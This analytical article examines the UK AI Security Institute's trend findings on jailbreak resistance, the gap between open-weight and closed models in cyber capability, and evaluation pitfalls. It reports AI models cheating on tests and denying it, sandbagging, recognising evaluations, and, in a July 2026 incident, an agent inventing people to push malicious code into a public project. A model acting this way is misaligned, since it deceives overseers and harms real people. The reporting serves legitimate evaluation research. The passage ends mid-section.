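In the institute's main comparison, testers attacked two models' safeguards against biological misuse. They defeated the first model's safeguards with a publicly known weakness, which took 10 minutes to find and apply. For the second, they had to develop a new and more complex method, which took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

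This is a comparison of two models, on one category of request, by one team. It shows that at least one developer made its safeguards much harder to defeat, but it doesn't establish a trend across the industry. In its launch post, AISI claims only that the expert time required is increasing "for certain models" and categories.

The UK government's press release was less careful, describing a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". That sounds like two successive models from one company, but the institute doesn't say whether the same company made both. If different companies made them, some of the difference may be between companies rather than over time. In the press, Computer Weekly reported a significant improvement in safeguards, while BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* stressed how far they lag behind capabilities.

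The PDF edition of the AI Security Institute's report gives success rates of 98% for the first attack and 89% for the second. The testers would presumably have needed more time to reach 98% on the second model. According to the chart's caption, a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

The factor of 40 is very imprecise, because the time it takes to find a weakness depends partly on luck. If testers had the same chance of success in every minute of work, two equally strong systems would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the true ratio would run from barely above 1 to about 1,600. The assumption is crude, since testers try known weaknesses first, but the calculation shows that a single search per model can establish little about the size of an improvement.

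The kind of attack each model required is better evidence of the improvement than the hours. The testers defeated the first model's safeguards with a public method but had to invent a new one for the second. They had probably also become more skilled between the two tests. Davies says his team responds with more sophisticated attacks every time developers make progress. If so, the hours understate the improvement.

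### Uneven protection

The institute also made three comparisons between recent models or between different uses of the same model. The table combines the times in the report's PDF edition with the figures from Davies' talk.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Same model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
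| Open-weight model against well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The chart labels all three gaps "+10x", although the second is much larger. One model's safeguards took five hours to defeat for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so the biological result alone would greatly overstate how well the model was protected. The safeguards of the older model in the main comparison also took 10 minutes to defeat for biological misuse.

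Companies started with biology. The International AI Safety Report (2026) explains that several of them strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The institute also suggests that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block. Cyber security is harder because defenders need much of the same information as attackers. Some monitors cover only one kind of misuse. The institute found that even within a single category, models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

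Some evidence suggests that cyber safeguards have since improved. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that the institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes in the table, but the two figures come from different tests, and the Trends Report doesn't specify which non-biological requests the institute used. After this test, OpenAI changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem in the system it received.

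Differences between companies have persisted. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat the safeguards on each of four leading models. The cost was more than a hundred times higher for the strongest safeguards than for the weakest. FAR.AI estimated spending, while the institute measured hours. FAR.AI also used mostly known methods, so a determined expert might still defeat the strongest safeguards. But an attacker who can choose between companies will choose the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable of the task.

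Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards instead of getting around them, so an attacker may need less than the 20 minutes shown in the table. Even so, that time is close to the 30 minutes for the weaker provider in the first row, so keeping a model's parameters secret does little good if the company invests little in safeguards.

### Do better models resist better?

The institute tested whether more capable models are harder to fool, as they might be if they recognise harmful requests more easily. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its resistance to attacks from a public competition the institute had run with the security firm Gray Swan AI. Resistance was measured by the attacks' success rate across many kinds of misuse, so it can't be compared directly with the hours in the earlier comparisons.

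The result was an R² of 0.097. To calculate R², one fits a straight line through the points and compares how far they lie from the line with how far they lie from their plain average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² ranges from 0, when the line predicts no better than the average, to 1, when every model lies exactly on the line. The R² of 0.097 here means that capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in predicting its robustness by only about 5%, because the square root of 1 − 0.097 is about 0.95.

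Davies acknowledges that more capable models tend to do a little better, but the correlation is weak, at about 0.31. With fewer than about 40 models, a correlation of this size would not be statistically distinguishable from zero. Even a statistically significant correlation wouldn't show that capability caused the improvement, since companies may also spend more on protecting their best models.

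The AI Security Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their defences. The low R² alone can't support this, because it doesn't show what explains the rest of the variation. The comparison between request categories is stronger evidence, because a single model was 30 times harder to defeat on biological misuse than on other requests, though its general capability was the same in both tests. Davies also attributes the large gains to targeted investment, such as separate monitors and extra training.

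Greater capability can make a system easier to attack if its monitor doesn't keep up, because the model may be able to interpret exchanges that a weak monitor can't. Developers who improve a model therefore need to improve its defences too.

### What imperfect safeguards can buy

The institute argues that developers have reason to spend heavily on safeguards even if experts can defeat every one, because safeguards can delay misuse. It uses the term "adaptation buffer", which it credits to a 2025 essay by Helen Toner, for the period between when defenders know of or foresee a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it in practice.

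The argument starts from the fact that better algorithms and more efficient computing make it cheaper each year to build a model with a given level of skill. If the cost fell by a factor of three a year, a model that cost $100 million would cost about $11 million two years later. More organisations could then afford to build one, and it would be very hard to ensure that all of them protected it well. Safeguards on today's leading models can't stop the capability from becoming cheap and widely available, but they can delay it. In the meantime, governments can pass rules, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

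Imperfect safeguards can still be useful. If an expert needs seven hours to defeat a model's safeguards, they may stop most novices, and a developer that discovers the expert's method can block it. But the delay only helps if defenders use the time to act.

The main objection is that the buffer may be too short. Even if nobody could defeat the safeguards on any closed model, an attacker could wait for an open-weight model with the same skill. For cyber skills, the AI Security Institute estimated that wait at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Strengthening the safeguards on closed models therefore adds little time beyond a certain point. A poorly protected closed model with the same skill could end the buffer even sooner.

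The institute accepts much of this, since falling costs are part of its own argument. Two things may make the buffer longer than the lag. Defenders who anticipate a capability can start preparing before it appears. Developers of open-weight models may also be able to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns the skill. The institute saw early evidence for this in 2025 but was unsure how precise and effective the technique would be in practice.

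Whether a few months are enough depends on the threat. A company can install an available security update within hours, so even a short delay could prevent many cyber attacks. Developing a vaccine or building a network to detect new pathogens usually takes much longer. A short delay is therefore least likely to give defenders enough time in biology, where the institute found the strongest safeguards.

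## How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

The safeguards on a closed model can delay misuse only until someone releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. In December 2025, the Trends Report estimated that delay at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. In July 2026, the institute published its own measurement of four to seven months for cyber skills. The two similar ranges come from different tests, and the institute calculated them in opposite directions.

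### Counting the months

The Trends Report starts from the closed models. For each leading one, the AI Security Institute found the first open model that matched or beat its score, and counted the months between the two release dates. Here is an invented example with data up to the end of September 2025:

| Closed model | Score | Released | First open model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
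| A | 40 | January 2024 | July 2024 | 6 months |
| B | 50 | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 months |
| C | 60 | December 2024 | None yet | At least 9 months |

Models A and B have an average lag of five months. That average leaves out Model C, which no open model has matched after nine months. Counting C's lag as nine months raises the average to 6.3 months, which is still too low because C remains unmatched. If an open model matched it in December 2025, the average would be 7.3 months. The median is safer here because, with C included, it is six months however long C stays unmatched.

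Leaving out unmatched models can also create a false trend. Suppose open models take either three or nine months to match a closed model, with equal probability, so the true average lag is always six months. Of the closed models released between three and nine months before the data end, only those with a three-month lag will have been matched. A chart that leaves out the unmatched models would therefore show the average lag falling from six months to three.

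On its chart of general ability, the institute uses dotted red lines to mark the closed models that no open-weight model has matched. It doesn't explain whether or how it counts them in its four-month estimate.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. If an open model scores 49 in March against a closed model's 50, and no open model reaches 50 until July, requiring an equal score adds four months to the lag. A looser standard shortens it. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in late January 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had come out in late November and mid-December. Kimi was competitive on structured cyber tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If "competitive" counts as a match, the lag was two months or less on the structured tasks, but Kimi had not caught up on the other skills.

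### Why the 2025 estimate was a range

The four-month figure comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Version 2.2 of the index combined eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and work in several languages. The eight-month figure comes from METR's time horizons. The range of "four to eight months" therefore reflects the results of two different tests, not a margin of error around one estimate.

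The AI Security Institute calls the eight-month lag an upper bound without saying why. One possible reason is that METR tests only some open models, so an untested open model might have matched a closed one earlier than the chart shows.

The institute offers two explanations for the difference between the tests. Developers who are behind may tune their models more heavily to popular benchmarks, which would raise their index scores more than their real ability. Alternatively, open models may have particular trouble with long agentic tasks. If tuning is responsible, the four-month figure understates how far open models lag in general. If the trouble is with long tasks, both figures could be right, and open models would be close behind for some kinds of misuse and further behind for others.

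The institute's later cyber results support the second explanation, at least for 2026. Its cyber tasks are private, so developers could hardly have tuned their models to them, yet the best open model was only four months behind on the short tasks. On a long simulated attack, it was almost seven months behind.

The report's executive summary says the gap between open and closed models has narrowed over the past two years. The chapter on open models says the gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, but that its size since then depends on the test used, so the report gives no clear trend for most of 2025. It also lists factors that could change the gap, including how much computing power and data a leading model needs, and whether the companies behind the best open models keep releasing them. The last of these could change quickly because it depends on the decisions of a few companies.

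#### Open-source or open-weight

The report distinguishes open-source models from open-weight ones because only open-source models come with their code and training data. But it uses "open-source" in its gap estimates and both chart captions. Few of the strongest downloadable models come with their training data, so the estimates must mostly describe open-weight models. Fully open-source models were probably further behind closed ones.

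The slip makes little difference for misuse, because an attacker needs only the parameters. But readers who want to inspect how a model was made could take the report to mean that fully transparent models were within eight months of the frontier. The institute's 2026 post uses "open weight" throughout.

### The institute's own measurement

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI instead starts with a new open-weight model, finds the leading closed model with about the same results, and measures how much earlier that closed model was released. This method doesn't exclude any closed model for lack of a match. However, it measures the lag only at the level open models have already reached, so it can't show how long they will need to reach the level of today's best closed models.

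The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released. Each model tried 70 short tasks five times each, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Both also attempted The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with the usual limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
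|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The post's opening summary gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for both models, but V4-Pro doesn't fit that range. On the simulated network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then. The range describes only the results of GLM-5.2, the better of the two models, on two kinds of test.

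The result for the short tasks is more reliable. It held at all four difficulty levels, and the open-weight models were still comparable to the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the token limit to 50 million. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, perhaps because it lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

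The institute puts the earlier lag at 6 to 10 months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It had not published those tests, and the post doesn't list the models or give separate figures for short tasks and networks. The newer lag of four or five months on short tasks is clearly shorter, but the seven-month lag on the simulated network falls within the earlier range, so the evidence that the gap has narrowed there is much weaker.

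The older figure also gives reason to doubt that the Trends Report's estimate is a good guide to cyber risk. For the same year, outside data on general ability showed a lag of four to eight months, while the institute's own cyber tests showed six to ten. If the institute already had those results in December 2025, it had a better number for cyber security than the one it published.

#### Cheaper attempts

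The institute found that the open-weight models cost much less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if the model fails through bad luck, but not if it fails at the same step every time. The institute tested the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

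On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Neither model needed repeated attempts, so V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper for work within its ability. An attacker who wants to try the same simple attack on thousands of targets may care more about this price difference than about a lag of a few months.

#### Limits of the result

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It also warns against inferring anything about other abilities from its cyber result. This matters particularly for biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter. For example, developers may leave dangerous biological material out of the training data but keep the code that makes a model good at both programming and hacking.

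GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in capability the institute had seen. The institute also warned that the measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, provided an early test of that question within weeks. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. It later published them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had jointly tested the model by 23 July.

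The joint assessment, published by CAISI (2026), found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Full control of the target program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model earns credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 never reached that last stage, which lets an attacker take over the target. The American models' average score is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

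Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. CAISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone gives it access to the network and tells it to attack. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 is an unreliable attacker, but its weights are now public and anyone who has them can keep trying.

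The assessment gives no lag in months, but the institute's earlier results on the same range allow a rough estimate. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. Kimi K3 averaged 17 in July, which puts it about five months behind the frontier, compared with nearly seven for GLM-5.2. This estimate assumes that the test conditions were the same, and a one-step difference between averages of ten runs means little. The lag may well be longer in exploit development. Two agencies that placed Kimi K3 on a common scale of cyber ability warn that its position is unusually uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

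### When the gap narrows and widens at once

The institute reports that open models have narrowed the gap, even though the lag was four months in the 2025 index and 4 to 7 months in 2026. These two figures don't show a change over time because the first is for general ability and the second is for cyber. Open models may have started further behind in cyber, so their lag there could have shrunk to 4 to 7 months even if their general lag grew.

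The gap in ability can grow even as the lag in months shrinks. If the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every eight months and open models are eight months behind, closed models can handle tasks twice as long as open models can. If the doubling time then falls to four months and the lag to five, closed models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long.

In 2026, GLM-5.2 similarly matched closed models that were only four to seven months old, but newer models had already overtaken those by a wide margin. The lag in months was shorter than in 2025, but Kimi K3 was 11.5 steps behind the leading models on the simulated network, and no open model had done better at the time.

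The lag also grows until a better open model comes out, so an estimate made just after a strong open release will be lower than one made just before. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks on the day it came out. If no better open model had followed, the lag would have been five months a month later.

### What the lag means for defenders

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders, much like the adaptation buffer. Most organisations have less preparation time than the full lag, because the lag only helps those with access to the closed model. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so many defenders could not start preparing with it when the lag began.

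This period also ends permanently, because a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A single sufficiently capable release can end it, so the shortest plausible lag is more useful for planning than the average.

After the Astra models solved Zero Energy, Peter Haigh used a lag of 4 to 6 months from the institute's reporting to forecast when open models would have comparable cyber abilities. In the National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), quoted by Help Net Security, he concluded that they "will likely become available in open models during 2027".

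GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of four to six months would end between January and March 2027. The institute's published upper figure of seven months would move the end only to April. "During 2027" allows for a lag more than twice as long.

The forecast's main assumption, that the lag will hold after a large jump, is its weak point, because the institute said in July that its result could not predict this. Mythos Preview allows a partial check, since open models would have matched it between August and November 2026 if the lag had stayed at 4 to 7 months. AISI's blog index of 25 November lists no new lag estimate and no cyber test of an open-weight model after Kimi K3. An open model may have caught up, but the institute has published no result showing that the lag held.

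Even so, the forecast is a sensible basis for defence, because organisations that wait for proof may run out of time for the slower work. If the forecast is wrong by six months, they will have replaced vulnerable systems somewhat earlier than necessary. Haigh advises them to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, update or monitor, and to assume until then that attackers may already be inside.

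Police and legislators also need time to prepare. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, observes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models, whose developers can detect it and cut off the user. It recommends that the UK clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals use them routinely. When a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no company with a record of what happened.

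## What can distort a two-year trend line

A line through two years of scores shows how much AI models improved only if the tests stayed the same. The institute's staff changed the tests' budgets and tools and, in 2026, the agents' access to the internet. Some models also now cheat or detect that they are being tested, which makes their scores harder to trust. Some of these changes make progress look faster than it was, and others make it look slower.

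### Token budgets

A token budget lowers a model's score if the model could have made good use of more tokens. By 2026, testers could no longer safely assume that this effect was small. According to AISI's March 2026 study with Irregular, they had assumed this because many models stopped making progress early in a long task, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost. But in Irregular's own tests, success on hard tasks had risen from near zero to roughly 60% as new models came out, so a model might now succeed on many hard tasks if it had enough tokens.

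AISI followed this up in July with a larger study of agents in cyber security, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. Staff raised each model's token budget in steps and recorded how its score changed. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On mathematical and academic questions, the gain was about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. On the healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where it can't. If so, token caps probably had a large effect on the Trends Report's cyber and software scores, and little effect on its chemistry and biology questions, which require answers of a few hundred words.

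A token cap that applies equally to all tasks will stop agents on the longest ones first, because those need the most tokens. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The number of tokens rose with human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb also has token use rising with task length, but faster than that formula allows: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Even with a power of 1.0, a 40-hour week takes only 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute, so a one-minute task would have to use over 400,000 tokens for a week's work to use a billion.

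This holds newer models back more than older ones. Suppose a test has 50 short tasks that fit within the cap and 50 long ones that don't:

| | Older model | Newer model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks it can solve | 20 | 40 | |
| Long tasks it can solve with enough tokens | 1 | 30 | |
| Score with the cap | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Score without the cap | 21% | 70% | 49 points |

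The older model would have failed nearly all the long tasks anyway, so the cap lowers its score by only one point. The cap lowers the newer model's score by 30 points, so the measured improvement is less than half of the actual improvement.

AISI found the same pattern in its cyber tests. At the current frontier, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, as AISI had estimated for a slightly longer period, it would have doubled about every 2.9 months at the larger one. The larger budget would then have made the horizon about 2.4 times as long for the oldest of these models and seven times as long for the newest.

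The 60% figure is less certain than the finding that the trend gets steeper. The longest task AISI reported in May takes an expert 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours probably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. In May, AISI judged that success rates without the small cap were too high to calculate a horizon. It has since used a penalised fit, which can give a finite horizon even when a model hardly ever fails, but that horizon depends partly on the penalty.

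The eight-month doubling time in the Trends Report is probably less affected by this problem, because most of the models behind it date from the years when extra tokens made little difference. The trends measured in 2026 are more susceptible. Testers can also overstate growth if they give each new generation a larger token budget without retesting the old models, since some of the rise then comes from the budget.

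AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and reports how their success changes with the budget. It is also trying to find the budget beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. Such predictions would save a lot of money. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. At that price, ten runs on each of 70 tasks would cost about $118,000 for one model, although most tasks would need far fewer tokens.

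### Testers who get better at testing

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance out of it, which includes writing instructions, supplying tools and building the scaffold. The institute's staff presumably got better at it over the two years in which the models improved. If they tested a 2023 model with a 2023 scaffold and a 2025 model with a 2025 scaffold, part of the rise would come from their own engineering, so the trend line would be too steep.

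The institute's two-week scaffold experiment added 9.8 percentage points to one model's cyber score. The best score on apprentice-level tasks rose by about 41 points, so one such improvement would explain roughly a quarter of that rise. Several improvements could occur in two years, though later ones may add less. Scaffold improvements matter more for hard tasks, where scores are close to zero, because a slightly better scaffold could make the difference between no success and the first one.

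A better scaffold also makes a token cap less restrictive. The improved scaffold reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens, so 2.5 million tokens with it would achieve about as much as 19 million with an unoptimised one. Better scaffolds can therefore hide some of the increasing amount by which a fixed cap lowers newer models' scores.

The AI Security Institute was looking for better scaffolds while it collected its data. Its blog index shows that it offered a bounty for new ones in November 2024. In July 2025 it published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which it describes as a way to calibrate risk assessments through rigorous elicitation. A shared protocol should make it easier to treat different models comparably, but this one came out only a few months before the Trends Report's data end and couldn't correct earlier scores.

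In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute says that it does not always try a scaffold tailored to the model it is testing, so some models may have had more help than others. Retesting older models each time staff improved a scaffold would be the simplest remedy, but the report doesn't state whether they did this. Even a shared scaffold may favour some models, because its designers usually develop it with a particular model, often their newest.

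Faults in the tests can have a similar effect. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of agent tests for problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. Either can make a capable model fail. If staff then repair a broken tool, later models will score higher even if they are no more capable. Refusals could instead push the trend line down, because a newer model with stricter training might decline a dangerous task it could easily do. Testing models with reduced safeguards helps, but the institute does not always have access to them.

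### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In the institute's cyber tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and tried to get the testing software to leak the answer, all without being told to cheat. The post's subtitle refers to all of AISI's capability evaluations, but the data come from cyber tests.

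AISI had a language model read the record of each run and flag attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in at least 67 of 475 runs, and all five percentages are consistent with 475 runs per model, or five attempts at each of 95 tasks. The rates are minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of the model's training matter more.

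Successful cheating raises a score if the testers don't catch it. It makes a trend line too steep only if newer models gain more from it than older ones did. All five models came out after the period covered by the Trends Report's data, so these results don't show how often the models on its charts cheated. Some may well have, since other researchers had already reported cheating in leading models by mid-2025.

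If each of GPT-5.4's detected cheating attempts had succeeded, escaped notice and turned a failure into a success, its score would be about 14 percentage points too high. That is a rough upper limit, and the true effect is probably far smaller. AISI says that its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and that it knows of no published result that includes a successful cheat.

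That is reassuring, but how much so depends on how thorough the review was. Testing 30 models ten times on each of 70 tasks would produce 21,000 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. AISI doesn't say whether staff read all of them, only the successful ones, or a sample. Reading the successful ones would be enough to catch inflated scores, as long as the reader recognised the shortcut.

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, they did not consistently admit it, and they described cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In one case, staff had accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. If it had found the answer there, an automatic marker might have recorded the impossible task as solved. AISI also notes that cheating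 significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Deliberate underperformance and test awareness

A model could also deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this to hide a dangerous skill until after release. If newer models did this more than older ones, the trend line would be too flat and could miss a real advance altogether.

The Trends Report confirms that models, including open-weight models several generations old, can sandbag (deliberately underperform) when told to. To check whether they also do it unprompted, AI Security Institute staff ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. The monitor found no model that stated in its reasoning that it meant to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently, but the report doesn't describe what it did or whether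 its score changed.

If the monitor never missed a case and the transcripts were independent, finding no cases in 2,700 transcripts would put the true rate of stated intent below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the monitor caught only one case in ten, the limit would be about 1%. Neither rate would noticeably change an average score unless the cases were concentrated in one model or one dangerous task.

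However, the search could only find models that wrote down their intention to underperform. A model that deliberately underperformed without saying so would look much like one that made a mistake. In the institute's experiments with small models, monitors that read only the text became less accurate as tasks got harder. A deception probe, which looks for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity, worked well at all levels of difficulty. But the probe also became less accurate with a larger model that used tools on a more complex task. Sandbagging was harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to do badly.

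Recent models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning, and they could presumably underperform in the same way. AISI found that Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step in which it cheated, because the model itself determines how much it writes. If the same search found no signs of underperformance today, that would be weaker evidence than it was in 2025, given the trend that AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes.

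Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that recent leading models say when they think they are being evaluated, and that this could make safety tests unreliable. In an experiment published by the AI Security Institute in April 2026, an agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures. It also inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

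A model that recognises a test might try harder, hold back ("sandbagging"), or break the rules because it thinks nothing in the test is real, so its capability score could rise or fall. Recognising a test is more of a problem when the test measures behaviour, such as whether a model will copy itself unprompted, because a model can behave well just for the test but can't solve a hard cyber task just by knowing it is a test. The institute has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but it has not published an estimate of how much sandbagging or test awareness affects its trend lines.

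### New conditions after the July 2026 incident

The institute used to give agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a real attacker would have it. It ended that default after a test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs that used seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. The agents had internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off.

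Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

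Two details of the incident could affect evaluation scores. One agent left messages, accounts and files online that later agents found and used, so the results of those later runs would reflect other agents' work as well as the model's own skill. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, which could lower its score. AISI said it would audit past evaluations for similar behaviour. If earlier agents also left help for later ones, some existing scores may need correcting.

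After the pause that followed the incident, AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had introduced tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs its tests. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access. Anthropic imposed similar conditions on outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that these organisations must isolate the models, with no internet access by default, and monitor them throughout.

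Without the internet, agents can't download a missing tool or look up a solution, whether legitimately or to cheat. Later scores may therefore be lower than they would have been under the old conditions, and a trend line across both periods would rise too slowly or might even fall. The new monitoring could have the same effect if it stops a run that would have succeeded. But the review of test design could raise scores, because AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

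AISI hasn't published scores for the same models and tasks with and without internet access, so the size of its effect is unknown. The effect may be small if staff install the necessary tools in advance. The Astra models solved Zero Energy offline, so the best models can do very difficult work without looking anything up.

The new conditions don't affect the charts in the Trends Report, which stop in October 2025, but they will make a second edition harder to compare with the first. The institute could measure the difference by retesting some older models under the new conditions. An open-weight model would be a good reference because the institute can keep a copy and rerun it after every change, whereas a company may withdraw an old closed model. One reference model would not be enough, though, because lack of internet access may affect some models more than others.

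### Which trend claims hold up best

Large improvements on fixed tasks are the most reliable. The best score on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose by about 41 percentage points. If better scaffolds account for 10 of these points, undetected cheating for 14, and lucky scores, which a best-so-far line tends to pick up, for another 10, seven points of real improvement remain. Repeated work on the scaffolds could have contributed more than 10 points, but 14 is very high for cheating that nobody noticed, and the calculation leaves out progress that token caps may have hidden. The rise in self-replication scores, from under 5% to over 60%, is even larger. Biology scores rose from about 23% to 61%, and token caps, scaffolds and internet access probably matter much less for short written answers than for agent tasks.

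The direction of the trends is also more certain than their speed. Errors leave a trend's slope unchanged only if they affect all models equally. A token cap affects some models more than others, and changing it made the institute's recent trend about 60% steeper. The eight-month doubling time is therefore good evidence that the length of cyber tasks models could finish grew rapidly, but a poor basis for predicting what they will be able to do in a given month.

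The date a model first reaches a milestone is less reliable than either, because it depends on a few percentage points that a better scaffold or a larger budget can easily add.

Claims that models cannot yet do something are the least reliable, because small token budgets, basic scaffolds and deliberate underperformance make a model look less capable than it is. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so even Claude Mythos Preview would have failed every time under the 2.5-million-token cap used in the time-horizon tests.

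## How the report was received and used

The British government presented the Trends Report as good news about safeguards, while several specialist writers read the same results as a warning. In the House of Lords, ministers often mentioned the institute's testing but rarely its results. There is little public evidence that any figure in the report changed a decision.

### What the government said

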